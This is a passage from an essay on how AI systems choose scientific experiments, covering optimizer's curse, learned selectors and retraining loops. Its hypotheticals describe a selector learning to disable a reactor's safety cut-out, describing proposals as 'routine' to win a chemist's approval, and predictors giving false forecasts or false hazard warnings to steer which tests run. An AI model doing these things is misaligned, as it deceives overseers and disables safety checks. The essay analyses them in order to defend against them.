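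The Scientist AI design already has a defence, because the predictor averages over its theories. Ben-Haim reports that Smith and Winkler showed that ranking options by their posterior averages removes the optimizer's curse. Someone who knew that such experiments yield about 0.3 bits, and that the scores contain errors of 0.1, would attribute a score of 0.45 mostly to luck. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where to get the necessary probabilities. Bengio and colleagues can answer that their prior over theories supplies them. But the trained predictor only approximates the posterior, and selection can favour experiments that the approximation overrates. In the Ant task, averaging several networks recovered slightly more than half of the loss. Networks trained on the same data may share many of their errors, which averaging does not remove.

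Pessimism goes further. Trabucco and colleagues trained their *conservative objective model* $\hat f$ to minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\hat f] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[\hat f]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\hat f - y)^2\big].$$

The last term is the ordinary prediction error on the data $D$. For the first term, the program searches for designs $\mu$ that the half-trained model scores highly. Training then lowers the predictions for these designs and raises the predictions for real data, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it does so. On a common scale, the method's average score over the seven tasks was 0.985, compared with 0.75 for plain search and 0.85 for averaging several networks.

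Even in the inventors' own tests, the conservative model scored slightly lower than plain search on the DNA task, at 0.95. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, the model doesn't overrate the designs the search finds, but only on average and only within a set number of search steps. If $\alpha$ is too large, the search stays within the data.

That last limit is a problem for a selector that chooses experiments for their information, because experiments close to past ones usually provide the least. The chemist could instead leave the information score unchanged and be pessimistic only about harm, for example by using the highest probability of fire that any well-supported theory gives. This would catch a hazard that one theory predicts but the average hides. It would also block many new experiments that are safe, and it would miss any hazard that none of the theories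 predicts.

### Stricter thresholds for longer lists

The lab could also tighten the harm check as the list grows. Suppose the errors in the check's danger estimates follow a bell curve, and it blocks any experiment whose estimate comes within a set margin of the dangerous level. The next table gives the margin that keeps the chance of missing any harmful experiment at 1 per cent, and the number of harmless experiments the check would block if their true danger lay four error sizes below the dangerous level.

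| Number of harmful experiments | Margin needed, in error sizes | Harmless experiments blocked | Margin needed if large errors are more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 5 per cent | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 39 per cent | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 77 per cent | 9.3 |

The margin grows slowly, but the check soon blocks most of the useful experiments. The lab doesn't know how many of its 10,000 candidates are harmful, so to be safe it would have to use the last row. The last column assumes errors of the same typical size but with a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a bell curve. With a margin of six or more, the check would block nearly every harmless experiment in the example. To choose the right column, the lab would need to know how often its predictor makes very large errors, which are the ones it has seen least often.

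Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the system's releases. They leave to future work a threshold that adapts to the predictor's estimated error. If the lab counts only the experiments it runs as releases, a round in which the selector searches 10,000 candidates uses no more of the allowance than a round in which it searches three.

### A second opinion

A lab can't reliably measure the risk of its chosen experiments with the same predictor that helped choose them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reports the same mistake in management research. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions sampled from one leading journal, 53 used a model estimated from data to calculate the chosen policy's benefit. This method can show large benefits that don't exist, even when all the usual justifications for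 it hold.

A separately trained checker would help if its errors were independent of the first check's. Suppose it also misses 1 per cent of harmful experiments. Only one harmful experiment in 10,000 would then get past both checks, and the selector's risk in the main example would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. But if the second checker missed a tenth of the harmful experiments that the first one missed, the risk would be about 10 per cent.

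To catch hazards that the training data don't reveal, the checker needs other evidence, such as accident records that the first predictor never saw. Training a second predictor on the same data from a different random start isn't enough, because both would approximate the same posterior. The better they were trained, the more closely their predictions would match, even about those hazards.

The checker also has to stay outside the search. If the program that generates candidates can try again whenever the checker rejects one, it will eventually find a flawed candidate that passes both checks. The glider-wing study limited predicted uncertainty and distance from the training data during its search, then tested the selected wings in 60 external runs to see whether those limits had been strict enough. The chemist could similarly run the selected experiment on a few milligrams of catalyst first,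 if the hazard shows up at that scale.

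## What changes when the selection rule is learned

Up to this point, people wrote the selector's formula and trained only the predictor. Researchers now often train the selector too. A trained selector can plan several experiments ahead and search spaces far too large to list. But the chemist can no longer read the lab's goal from one line of code. How much that matters depends on what the training rewarded.

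### A rule people can check by hand

When a lab wants a good result more than an explanation, a common fixed rule is *expected improvement*. Suppose the chemist stops asking why her catalyst fails and looks for the recipe that makes the most product. Her record so far, $f^*$, is 40 grams. For each untried recipe $x$, a Gaussian process predicts a yield $\mu$ with a standard deviation $s$. The rule scores the recipe by the average amount by which its yield $f(x)$ would beat the record, counting any failure to beat it as zero:

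$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,f(x)-f^{*})\big]=(\mu-f^{*})\,\Phi(z)+s\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-f^{*}}{s}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $z$. Suppose recipe A has a predicted yield of 42 grams, give or take 1, and recipe B has a predicted yield of 38 grams, give or take 10. A scores 2.0 grams and B scores 3.1, so the rule picks B, even though B will probably fall short of the record.

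An auditor can see from this formula that only a recipe's predicted yield and the uncertainty affect its score, and that raising either one always raises the score. A recipe can't win because of who suggested it or what it does to the reactor. The auditor can also work out that A would overtake B if A's predicted yield rose to about 43.1 grams. It is just as easy to see that the formula has no term for fires or for what can be learned from one trial about later trials.

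A neural network could take the same two numbers and return a score, but people would have to discover these properties by testing it case by case. They would then want to know how it was trained.

| Selector | What training rewards | How far ahead it looks | Do real results enter the reward? | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | No training | One experiment | No | Every score |
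| Network standing in for a formula | A high value on the formula, or a close match to it | One experiment or a simulated campaign | No | Its choices against the formula |
| Policy trained by trial and error in simulation | Success in simulated campaigns | Up to a whole campaign | No | Its behaviour in the simulator |
| Policy trained in a real laboratory | Whatever the laboratory measures | As long as the laboratory keeps counting | Yes | Its past record |
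| Language model | Imitating text, pleasing raters, finishing tasks | Varies | Sometimes | Its written reasons and notes |

### Networks that stand in for a formula

Bengio and colleagues would train two networks alongside the predictor. The *gain estimator* estimates an experiment's expected information gain from a description of the experiment. The *generator* proposes experiments. It is a GFlowNet, a type of network that learns to produce candidates with a probability that depends on a reward.

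They want the estimator because an exact calculation averages over many theories and outcomes, which takes too long to do for every candidate. Its training examples come entirely from simulation:

1. An exploratory version of the current generator proposes an experiment.
2. The world model draws a theory that is relevant to the experiment from the posterior.
3. The predictor draws an outcome, assuming that the theory is true and that someone runs the experiment.
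4. A program computes $\log_2\big[p(y\mid\theta,\xi)/p(y\mid\xi)\big]$, and the estimator learns to predict this number from the description of the experiment.

Suppose the generator proposes the purified-gas run and the world model draws the poisoning theory. The number in the last step is then one of the two earlier payoffs, 0.85 bits if the simulated catalyst survives and −2.32 bits if it dies. With the usual squared-error training, the estimator learns to predict their average, which is the same 0.53 bits as before. The individual numbers vary so much that it would take about 90 of them to estimate the average for one experiment to within about 0.1 bits. The estimator can work with fewer if similar experiments have similar gains.

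The generator then trains on the estimator's output, which Bengio and colleagues call "the reward for choosing an experiment". A reward is surprising in a design meant to make reinforcement-learning agents unnecessary, but this one covers only a single experiment, and a program computes it from the predictor's probabilities. An experiment's actual result affects later proposals only by changing the posterior, as it would with a fixed formula.

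The procedure also corrects some of its own mistakes. If the estimator overrates a type of experiment, the generator proposes more of that type, and the new training examples bring the estimate down. The procedure can't correct the predictor's mistakes this way, because the estimator learns from the predictor's numbers. The estimator may also keep underrating experiments that the generator never proposes.

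Before the lab runs an experiment, people can still check the estimate by having a program do the full calculation for that one candidate. This shows whether the experiment is as informative as estimated, but not why the generator proposed it rather than another.

The generator should also be separate from the predictor. The 2026 training rules forbid rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its answers, even if those consequences are simulated. Expected information gain is a simulated consequence of running an experiment, so training the generator on it seems acceptable only if this training doesn't change the predictor's weights.

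#### Training on whole campaigns

In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) trained a network to choose a whole series of experiments. They wanted each choice to be fast because, in a survey that adapts to each answer, for example, respondents won't wait long for the next question. The network takes all past experiments and results and returns the next experiment within milliseconds.

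In training, a program draws a true hypothesis $\theta_0$ from the prior and simulates a campaign of $T$ experiments, with the network choosing each one. It then scores the complete record of the campaign, $h_T$:

$$\log \frac{p(h_T\mid\theta_0)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}p(h_T\mid\theta_\ell)}.$$

The other hypotheses, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_L$, are alternatives drawn from the same prior. The score is high if the true hypothesis explains the record much better than the alternatives do. Foster and colleagues prove that the average score never exceeds the expected information gain of the whole campaign and approaches it as $L$ grows. A single score can't exceed $\log(L+1)$, so with 1,000 alternatives the network's score is capped at about 10 bits.

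They illustrate the benefit of looking ahead with the example of dividing a line as evenly as possible using two cuts. A rule that optimizes one cut at a time puts the first at the halfway point, so the second can only halve one of the pieces. A rule that optimizes both cuts together puts them at one third and two thirds. In the chemist's lab, this kind of training could produce a rule that calibrates the sensor on the first day because doing so helps later, whereas the one-step formula never does this.

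The same training could teach the network to protect anything else that later experiments depend on, but only if the simulator includes it. In a simulator that contains only reactor settings and catalyst results, no choice affects the lab's budget or the off switch, so the network can't learn to protect them. The simulator's designers therefore partly determine what the network can pursue.

Checking a choice is also harder than before. An auditor who scored the calibration alone would wrongly call it a mistake, so she would have to simulate complete campaigns with and without it. A practical shortcut would be to flag every choice that the one-step formula rates poorly and ask which later experiment it is meant to help.

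### Trial and error in simulation

Foster and colleagues' method needs a simulator that lets a program calculate how a small change to an experiment would change its score. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that calculation. The network tries different choices, and training makes those that earned more reward more likely.

*Meta-Learning Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization* (2019) replaced expected improvement with a trained neural network called MetaBO. On shifted and rescaled copies of three standard test functions, MetaBO beat expected improvement by a large margin, particularly in the early trials. The shifts were at most 0.1 in each direction and the scales were between 0.9 and 1.1, so the network could learn roughly where the best point tends to be. A selector trained on a hundred catalysts that all worked best near 250 degrees might likewise start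 near 250 with a new one. That would usually save time, but the chemist couldn't see the preference because it would be stored in the network's weights.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, trained a single system to choose experiments and interpret the results. If $\theta^*$ is the true answer in a simulated campaign and $q_t$ is the system's estimated posterior after experiment $t$, the reward for that experiment is

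$$R_t=\log q_t(\theta^*)-\log q_{t-1}(\theta^*).$$

This is the same utility function that earlier turned the information formula into an expected-utility rule, the one for somebody who wants to believe the truth. The user can also tell ALINE at run time which unknowns or predictions matter. For example, the chemist could ask about poisoning and tell ALINE to ignore her sensor's drift, so she still chooses the question even though the method of choosing experiments is learned.

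Huang and colleagues prove, however, that the reward is lower than the true information gain by the average error in the system's own posterior. Suppose one experiment offers 0.9 bits, but the system would lose 0.5 of them by misreading the results, while another offers 0.6 bits that it would read correctly. Training favours the second. That may be sensible, since a lab can't use information that it misreads. But the choice of experiment then depends partly on the weaknesses of the network that interprets the results.

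In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended this system to use data from earlier campaigns. They stop the reward's training signal from reaching the part of the network that estimates the posterior, because the selector could otherwise raise its reward by altering the estimates. But selection and estimation still share most of one network, so the reward for selection may well change layers that the predictions depend on. A Scientist AI built this way would probably break the rule against rewarding the predictor for consequences.

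It is also unclear how far ahead their selector looks. Zhao and colleagues explain that the rewards for single experiments add up to the total for the campaign, but their published training formula credits each choice only with the improvement that immediately follows. If their code does the same, calibrating a sensor would get no credit, because the credit would go to the next day's run. An auditor would have to read the training code to determine the planning horizon.

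#### Measured gains, and a sharp drop

Zhao and colleagues compared several trained selectors on a task about consumer preferences. In each of ten rounds, a selector chose two baskets of goods for a simulated person to compare, with the aim of estimating five numbers that describe the person's tastes. One of the selectors was RL-BOED, a reinforcement-learning method that Tom Blau and colleagues introduced in 2022. The scores below are lower bounds on the information gained, averaged over 2,000 simulated campaigns. In the last two columns, the selectors also received records from five earlier people, who had either similar or unrelated tastes.

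| Selector | No extra records | Five similar people | Five unrelated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.05 | – | – |
| Foster and colleagues | 11.52 | 5.16 | 5.40 |
| RL-BOED | 14.34 | 2.56 | 2.84 |
| Huang and colleagues | 13.37 | 13.07 | 10.16 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 13.46 | 13.93 | 13.14 |

Without extra records, every trained selector clearly beats random choice, and RL-BOED does best. When extra records are added, RL-BOED does worst, and both it and the method of Foster and colleagues fall far below random choice. Even relevant records hurt these two selectors. Neither had seen such inputs in training, and their good scores on familiar inputs did not indicate that they would do badly on these.

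The selector that Zhao and colleagues built can handle misleading records because its training included both useful and misleading ones. It also has a filter that scores each earlier record for reliability and discards those that score 0.5 or less. People can read the filter's decisions, but the filter accounts for little of the selector's robustness. Without it, the score with unrelated records was still 12.97.

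### Rewards from a real laboratory

Everything so far happens in simulation, where the program has the true answer because it drew that answer itself. A real lab runs experiments to find the true answer, so it can't reward a selector for raising that answer's probability and has to reward something it can measure instead.

Suppose training rewards the selector for reducing the uncertainty in the records. A sensor has failed and reads "active" half the time regardless of the catalyst, but the predictor still gives its readings as much weight as in the first purified-gas run. Whatever the sensor reads, the records move from 50–50 to 90–10, and the selector gets a reward of 0.53 bits. A reward based on the truth would average −0.74 bits for the same run. Training on the recorded drop would therefore teach the selector to use the broken sensor whenever the lab starts on a new question.

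Now suppose the lab gives the selector one point for every run that produces a usable result. The reactor's automatic cut-out ends three runs in ten early, so a selector that finds a way to disable it averages 1 point per run instead of 0.7. The fixed formula created the same incentive, but an auditor could see it by working through the formula. With a learned rule, the incentive would emerge from experience, without anyone needing to put the cut-out in a model or on a list, as long as the selector could affect the cut-out.

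The chemist is part of this environment too. Suppose she approves 90 per cent of proposals described as "routine" and 30 per cent of the others. Given 20 of each, she would approve about 18 of the first kind and 6 of the second. That difference is a strong training signal for a selector rewarded for completed runs, which could learn to write "routine" without ever forecasting her reaction.

Slow feedback currently limits this kind of training. The 2,000 campaigns that Zhao and colleagues used just to test each selector would take a single lab about 55 years at one experiment a day. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists learning from "sparse, delayed, and noisy feedback" among the things AI systems still need to do. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can often check a candidate answer immediately.

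Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, make a similar point about battery materials. A standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and indicates only roughly whether a material is stable, while trying to make it can take months. They report that today's AI scientists work almost entirely on computers. Even in the best-known cases, people chose the problem, provided the data and defined success.

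The remedies Bisht and colleagues propose would affect safety in opposite ways. Training on scientific simulations would help by keeping real results out of the reward. But they also want AI scientists to have a lasting internal state that carries beliefs and "shifting objectives" through an investigation. Bengio and colleagues designed the Scientist AI without such a state because they think hidden goals could persist in it. If Bisht and colleagues are right that autonomous discovery needs one, developers will be under pressure to add it.

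### Language models that choose by reasoning

A language model can choose experiments without being trained to do so. The lab describes the goal in words, and the model reads the results and chooses the next experiment. The goal in the instructions is easy to read, but the model's choices also depend on its earlier training, which rewarded other things.

ARIA gave its Albert system the practical task of mixing 40 base compounds into the best possible material in a virtual world, where it paid for each experiment. In one version, the language model operated the instruments directly. In others, it could also write its own programs, keep notes on good strategies between attempts, or both. ARIA ran each version 50 times with each of four models and found "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from these additions. In some runs, the system wrote a useful optimizer, but in others it spent a long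 time debugging.

When a model writes an optimizer, people can read the resulting rule, although each attempt may produce a different one. The notes matter for another reason: they let results influence later choices without any change to the model's weights. A model could write down that the chemist approves proposals called "routine", and the next run would start with that knowledge. The chemist could at least find the sentence and delete it, which she can't do with a habit in a trained network.

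Kabra and colleagues' system combines language models with a fixed rule for the final choice. On a benchmark of altered physical laws, it recovered the correct formula in 68 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent for Bayesian optimization and less than 8 per cent for language models alone. It also recovered 31 per cent of simulated gene networks exactly, against 7 per cent for the best alternative. Its overall lead on the enzyme problems was small, but conventional Bayesian design needed 60 experiments to match what the system achieved with 20.

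The language models working alone solved none of the enzyme problems. They tended to propose standard textbook formulas without testing which variables mattered. Their failure can't be attributed to the lack of a selection rule alone, because they also lacked the program that fits formulas to data, and the main model was weak. Albert, which has no fixed selection rule, solved its chemistry world completely with a stronger model. So a strong language model can sometimes choose good experiments without a fixed rule, and the best reason to keep such a rule may be that people can check it.

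The model's written reasons are a weaker check than a formula because its choice need not follow from them. The chemist could test them by changing a detail that should not matter if the reasons are accurate, such as the order of the options, and seeing whether the choice changes. She could also calculate the expected information gain of each option and record how often the model picks one with a low value.

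Auditing the surrounding program isn't enough either. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the underlying language model accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for only 1.5 per cent. They also found that 12 leading models from four companies gave similar answers when asked for scientific hypotheses. A lab that uses one company's model to review the choices of another's may therefore get less independent advice than it expects.

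### Do systems that choose their own data win?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which Gwern first published in 2016, argues that competition will push developers towards agents, however strong the safety case for passive systems. Part of the argument is economic. If a human accounts for half of the time a process takes, making the rest instantaneous at most doubles its speed, so removing the human brings a large reward.

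Gwern's example of the pressure to remove human reviewers is high-frequency trading. By contrast, a chemist who spends ten minutes reviewing a day-long experiment adds less than 1 per cent to the time, so removing her would save little. But if a robotic lab runs a thousand experiments at once, reviewing them would take her about 167 hours, so there is much more to gain by removing her.

The other part of the argument is that agents will be better at learning, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose the chemist wants to find, to within a tenth of a degree, the temperature between 200 and 300 degrees at which her catalyst starts to sinter. Testing evenly spaced temperatures would take about 1,000 runs, but she needs only ten if she tests the midpoint of the remaining range each time and discards the half that can't contain the answer.

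This is a strong argument for choosing experiments, but the rule in the example is fixed and fits in one sentence. Much of Gwern's statistical evidence also involves rules that people can write down in advance, such as stopping a trial early once the answer is clear, or giving more measurements to the treatments that are hardest to estimate. The essay also cites a result that comparing two queues, instead of joining one at random, gives almost all the benefit of comparing more. The essay shows that a passive predictor is at a disadvantage without a selector, but it doesn't show that the selector has to be learned.

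Some direct comparisons favour fixed rules. Zhao and colleagues tested selectors on a psychology task in which a program uses 30 yes-or-no answers to estimate how sensitive a person is to a stimulus. Two classical methods, QUEST+ and Psi-marginal, did about as well as the trained selectors. The new system outperformed them only when it also received data from similar people, and its advantage was mostly in the first few questions.

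Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent should never do worse than a passive system, because it can always choose not to act. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to hold back. The trained selectors that did worse than random choice show how important this condition is, since they could also have chosen at random. He accepts that learned methods are harder to build and can need much more computing power, but he expects them to win in the end, by a growing margin as problems get harder. The results on altered physical laws and gene networks give this some support, although the winning system there combined learned proposals with a fixed rule for choosing among them.

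FunBO, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, learns acquisition functions in the form of short programs that an auditor can read and run by hand. A language model writes the programs, and the system tests each one on a set of optimization problems and has the model improve on the best ones. Its developers report that the resulting functions beat standard ones such as expected improvement and are competitive with functions learned for specific types of problem.

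A readable program that survives because it scored well may still contain a constant or an extra term that nobody can explain. But an auditor would notice a line that favoured temperatures above 290 degrees, and could delete it and see what changed. Short programs suit problems in which a few numbers describe each candidate, but it is less clear that they could choose among experiments described in ordinary language.

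### Where the goal leaves the rule

Once a network replaces the formula, "the goal is in the rule" is no longer literally true, because the lab then runs the network. I think this matters less than it seems to for selectors trained in simulation, because the goal is now in the training objective and the simulator, and people can still read both and use them to test the network. Foster and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each define a good choice with an equation. Bengio and colleagues define it in words that describe the standard formula for expected information gain.

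The more important change comes when real results determine the reward. A measurement such as "usable results per month" depends on the catalyst, the cut-out, the chemist's mood and many things that nobody has thought of. The selector can learn to raise the measurement through any of them. The lab still knows which measurement it rewarded, but it no longer has a complete statement of what the selector learned to pursue. Most of today's language models have already been trained this way, because human ratings are also real results.

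A lab can select for real consequences without meaning to. Suppose it trains ten selectors in simulation, tries each for a month and keeps the one that produced the most usable results. This is weak selection. By the reasoning that limited the risk from a short list of experiments, the selector it keeps is at most ten times as likely as one picked at random to have learned to disable the cut-out. If the lab repeated the process every month, each time training variants of the winner, that limit would grow tenfold with every round.

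## What retraining on selected experiments rewards

A lab that tries several selectors and keeps the one with the best record can end up selecting for tampering. A series of training runs can also reward predictors for influence, even though each run ignores what a predictor's answers lead to and so should not reward influence by itself. The selector uses the predictor's answers to choose experiments, and the results go into the data for the next predictor. In this *retraining loop*, each predictor affects what its successors learn from.

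### One training run and the next

Bengio and colleagues train each predictor on a dataset that stays fixed during the run. If today's predictor causes the lab to skip an experiment, the result will be missing from some later dataset, but today's training score stays the same. They say the current training signal therefore doesn't reward the predictor for trying to manipulate what data the lab collects in the future.

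Their ban on circular influence covers one training run at a time. Definition 3.6 rules out any causal model in which a predictor trained on the first $n$ observations influenced those same observations, but it allows that predictor to influence observation $n+1$. Remark 3.31 then lets developers include the observed consequences of its answers in a larger dataset for a later training run. Suppose the lab has 500 records, and the predictor trained on them leads the selector to choose the purified-gas run. The result becomes record 501. The next predictor trains on all 501 records, including the one that exists because of its predecessor's answers.

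Bengio and colleagues also assume that data collection is neutral, meaning that nobody has picked the data to make the resulting posterior bring about a particular effect. They think picking data that way would be hard to do on purpose and very unlikely to happen by accident. An information-seeking selector does use the predictor's own answers to pick the data, though not as an attack.

### Chosen data and an honest posterior

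Choosing experiments based on past results doesn't bias a correct posterior. Suppose the chemist hopes that the cause is poisoning but starts at 50–50 on whether it is. She does the purified-gas run once and repeats it only if the catalyst survives.

| Results | Chance of these results | Final probability of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Dies, so she stops | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Survives, then dies | 0.09 | 0.50 |
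| Survives twice | 0.41 | 0.988 |

The final probabilities, weighted by how likely each one was, average 0.5, her starting probability. Her hopes affected how many runs she did, but they couldn't push her beliefs towards poisoning on average.

The general reason is visible in Bayes' rule. If the lab chose experiment $\xi_i$ and got result $y_i$, then

$$p(\theta\mid\text{records})\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_i p(\xi_i\mid\text{earlier records})\;p(y_i\mid\theta,\xi_i).$$

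The first factor in the product is the chance that the lab would choose that experiment. If the choice depended only on earlier records, this factor is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. This holds whether the chemist, a formula or an earlier predictor made the choice.

Simple averages lack this protection. Suppose a catalyst survives half its runs, and a technician stops after a first failure but does a second run after a success. The survival rate in his notebook will be 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which averages 0.375. A predictor that merely copied the rate in each notebook would be too pessimistic.

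The cancellation requires two conditions. The first is that the lab records every result. Suppose sintering is the true cause and the lab does 20 purified-gas runs, but throws away the record whenever the catalyst dies. On average, records of two survivals remain. Each survival multiplies the odds of poisoning by nine, so a predictor that doesn't account for the missing records would give poisoning a probability of 98.8 per cent.

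The other condition is that the choice doesn't depend on anything outside the records. If the chemist chose the purified-gas run because she had smelled sulphur, her choice is evidence of poisoning. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by recording in their dataset both that a statement was true and that it was selected for observation. The selection can then update their ideal posterior, provided the posterior's theories describe how people select.

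Unbiased posteriors can still be used to steer people. Suppose poisoning has a probability of 0.3, and the chemist will buy an expensive gas purifier if she ever thinks poisoning is at least as likely as sintering. A test that always reveals the cause leads her to buy the purifier 30 per cent of the time. In a weaker test, the catalyst always survives if the cause is poisoning, and survives three times in seven if the cause is sintering. It survives 60 per cent of the time overall, and each survival raises the probability of poisoning to 0.5. With this test she buys the purifier twice as often, although every probability she sees is correct.

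Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*. The formula for expected information gain gives some protection against it, because the formula scores the revealing test at 0.88 bits and the weaker one at 0.28. A learned selector, or a language model that writes the candidate list, might not give that protection. The assumption that data collection is neutral therefore depends on the selector as much as on the accuracy of the records.

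### The forecast that avoids a test

So far we have assumed that the posterior is correct. Real predictors are approximations, and a lab has to choose which one to keep. Suppose it chooses by scoring their forecasts against the results of the experiments it actually runs.

It has two possible runs. The catalyst survives run A half the time and run B nine times in ten. The lab always does the run whose forecast is closer to 0.5, because that result seems less certain. It then charges the predictor the square of the gap between its forecast and the result, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the average charge is

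$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2 .$$

For a single run that happens whatever the forecast, the average loss is lowest when $q=p$, so honesty is best. But here the lab also uses the forecasts to choose which experiment to run, and it picks the one that looks less certain. An honest predictor reports 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, so the lab runs A and the average loss is 0.25. If the predictor instead reports 0.95 for A and 0.9 for B, the lab runs B and the average loss is 0.09. The false forecast for A adds no loss because the lab doesn't run A.

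The formula for expected information gain has the same weakness. With honest answers, the chemist's selector picks the purified-gas run, whose two outcomes are equally likely, and the loss is again 0.25. Suppose instead that the predictor reports the same chance of survival under poisoning as under sintering for the purified-gas and cooler runs, but slightly different chances, 0.06 and 0.04, for a repeat of yesterday's run. The repeat now has the only positive score, so the lab does it. The catalyst dies as expected, and the loss falls to about 0.05 even though the lab learns nothing.

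People who design rewards for human forecasters encountered this problem first. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) studies an expert who cares which decision a company makes only because it determines which of her forecasts the company can score. That alone makes an ordinary reward for accuracy fail. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes the failure as mechanical whenever someone always follows the advice and sees only the chosen option's outcome.

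*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives a starker case in which the expert also recommends the action. The best action leads to one of $m$ equally likely outcomes, and another action always leads to a bad outcome. Under a standard accuracy score, where higher is better, an honest forecast averages $1/m$ for the best action and 1 for the bad one. With four possible outcomes, the expert scores four times as much on average by recommending the bad action.

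Whether a learned predictor would come to behave like this depends on how the lab trains it. Plain fitting to recorded data doesn't teach this behavior. When run A happens, fitting moves the forecast for A towards the result, and likewise for run B, but the predictor gets no credit for having caused the easier run. It does get such credit when the lab compares several copies by their live accuracy, tunes the training settings to improve that accuracy, or uses reinforcement learning with live accuracy as the reward, all of which the 2026 training rules forbid.

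Plain fitting has a milder problem. Suppose the forecast for A is 0.95 by accident. The lab then keeps doing run B, gets no new data about A, and never corrects the mistake. If the forecast had been 0.6, the lab would have done run A and corrected it. So mistakes that make the predictor look confident last longer than ones that make it look unsure, although no training signal favours them.

A good posterior would limit this by separating uncertainty about whether A survives from uncertainty about A's chance of survival. It might put that chance at 0.95 but, with almost no data about A, leave the estimate very uncertain. A selector that chooses experiments to reduce uncertainty about the survival chance would then test A, whereas one that uses only the 0.95 would not.

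### Scoring forecasts for runs that might not happen

The standard remedy is to give every run some chance of happening, and to divide the loss from whichever run happens by its chance. If the lab does run $i$ with probability $D_i$ and the forecast for it has an average loss of $\ell_i$, the average total is

$$\sum_i D_i\cdot\frac{\ell_i}{D_i}=\sum_i \ell_i .$$

The forecasts still influence the probabilities $D_i$, but these cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by steering the choice. In the example, the honest forecast has a loss of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, while the false forecast has a loss of 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54, with A's loss listed first in each sum. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses this scaling to score several learning agents whose reports jointly determine an action.

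Chen and Kash describe every scoring rule that makes telling the truth the forecaster's only best policy, and prove that in all of them the part of the score that depends on the result includes division by the probability. They also report an earlier finding by Othman and Sandholm that no such rule exists if the decision maker never randomizes. A decision maker who always takes the top option can at best reward honesty about that option, and the forecasts for the others may be false.

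#### The price in a laboratory

The correction is right on average but noisy. Suppose the lab does its preferred run 95 per cent of the time and the other run 5 per cent of the time. If a predictor reports 0.95 for run A and the lab nevertheless does A and sees the catalyst die, the penalty is $0.95^2/0.05$, or about 18. This penalty keeps the false forecast from improving the predictor's expected score, but it occurs on average only once in 40 rounds. If the lab compares an honest copy with a dishonest one over 20 rounds each, the dishonest copy has about a 60 per cent chance of looking better.

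The problem grows with the number of candidate experiments. If the lab picks at random from a thousand candidates in 5 per cent of its rounds, each unfavoured experiment has about a one-in-20,000 chance of being run in a given round. A bad forecast for one of these experiments would count 20,000 times over if the lab ran it, but most comparisons would end before that happened.

The lab must also be willing to do every run on its list, including the very hot one. It could leave dangerous runs off the list, but then the predictor's risk reports would help determine which runs happen. Suppose a harm check blocks any run with a reported fire risk above 1 per cent. A predictor selected for live accuracy could report a 2 per cent risk for every run whose result is hard to forecast. The lab would do none of them, so it would never find out that the warnings were false. Dividing by the probability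 that a run is chosen can't help, because that probability is zero for a blocked run. Part of the remedy has to come from outside the loop, for instance by testing a sample of blocked runs at a scale too small to do damage.

#### Shares in the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a firm that always follows an expert's recommendation and never randomizes. They prove that the firm can reward honesty about only one feature of the recommended action's outcome, its expected value to the firm. It can still reward honest forecasts of facts the decision doesn't affect. Any attempt to reward other details of the outcome, such as the chance of a particular result, encourages the expert to recommend actions whose outcomes are easy to forecast. The payment schemes that work are equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the firm's project.

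Under one of the rules in Chen and Kash, for example, the expert reports the chance of success for each option, and the firm takes the option with the highest report, $q$. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expert receives $2q-q^2$ after a success and $-q^2$ after a failure. An honest expert whose best option has a true chance $p$ of success earns $p^2$ on average. That is 0.64 if the chance is 0.8 and 0.36 if it is 0.6, so the expert gains from anything that makes success more likely.

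This is ideal for a consultant, but it would give the predictor a stake in outcomes, which its training is meant to prevent. Even rewarding the predictor for information gained would give it a stake in what the lab does next.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who already have such a stake, and offers scoring rules that still make honesty in their interest. These rules would be of little use against a hidden goal, because the lab could compensate for what the predictor stood to gain only if it knew roughly what that was.

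#### Two predictors against each other

Another approach is to score two predictors against each other, so that one's gain is the other's loss. Suppose both report 0.9 for run B, but for run A the honest predictor reports 0.5 and the dishonest one reports 0.95. If the lab runs B, their forecasts are equally good and neither gains. If it runs A, the dishonest predictor loses by 0.20 on average. A predictor no longer gains by making the lab switch to an easier run, because that run is easier for both.

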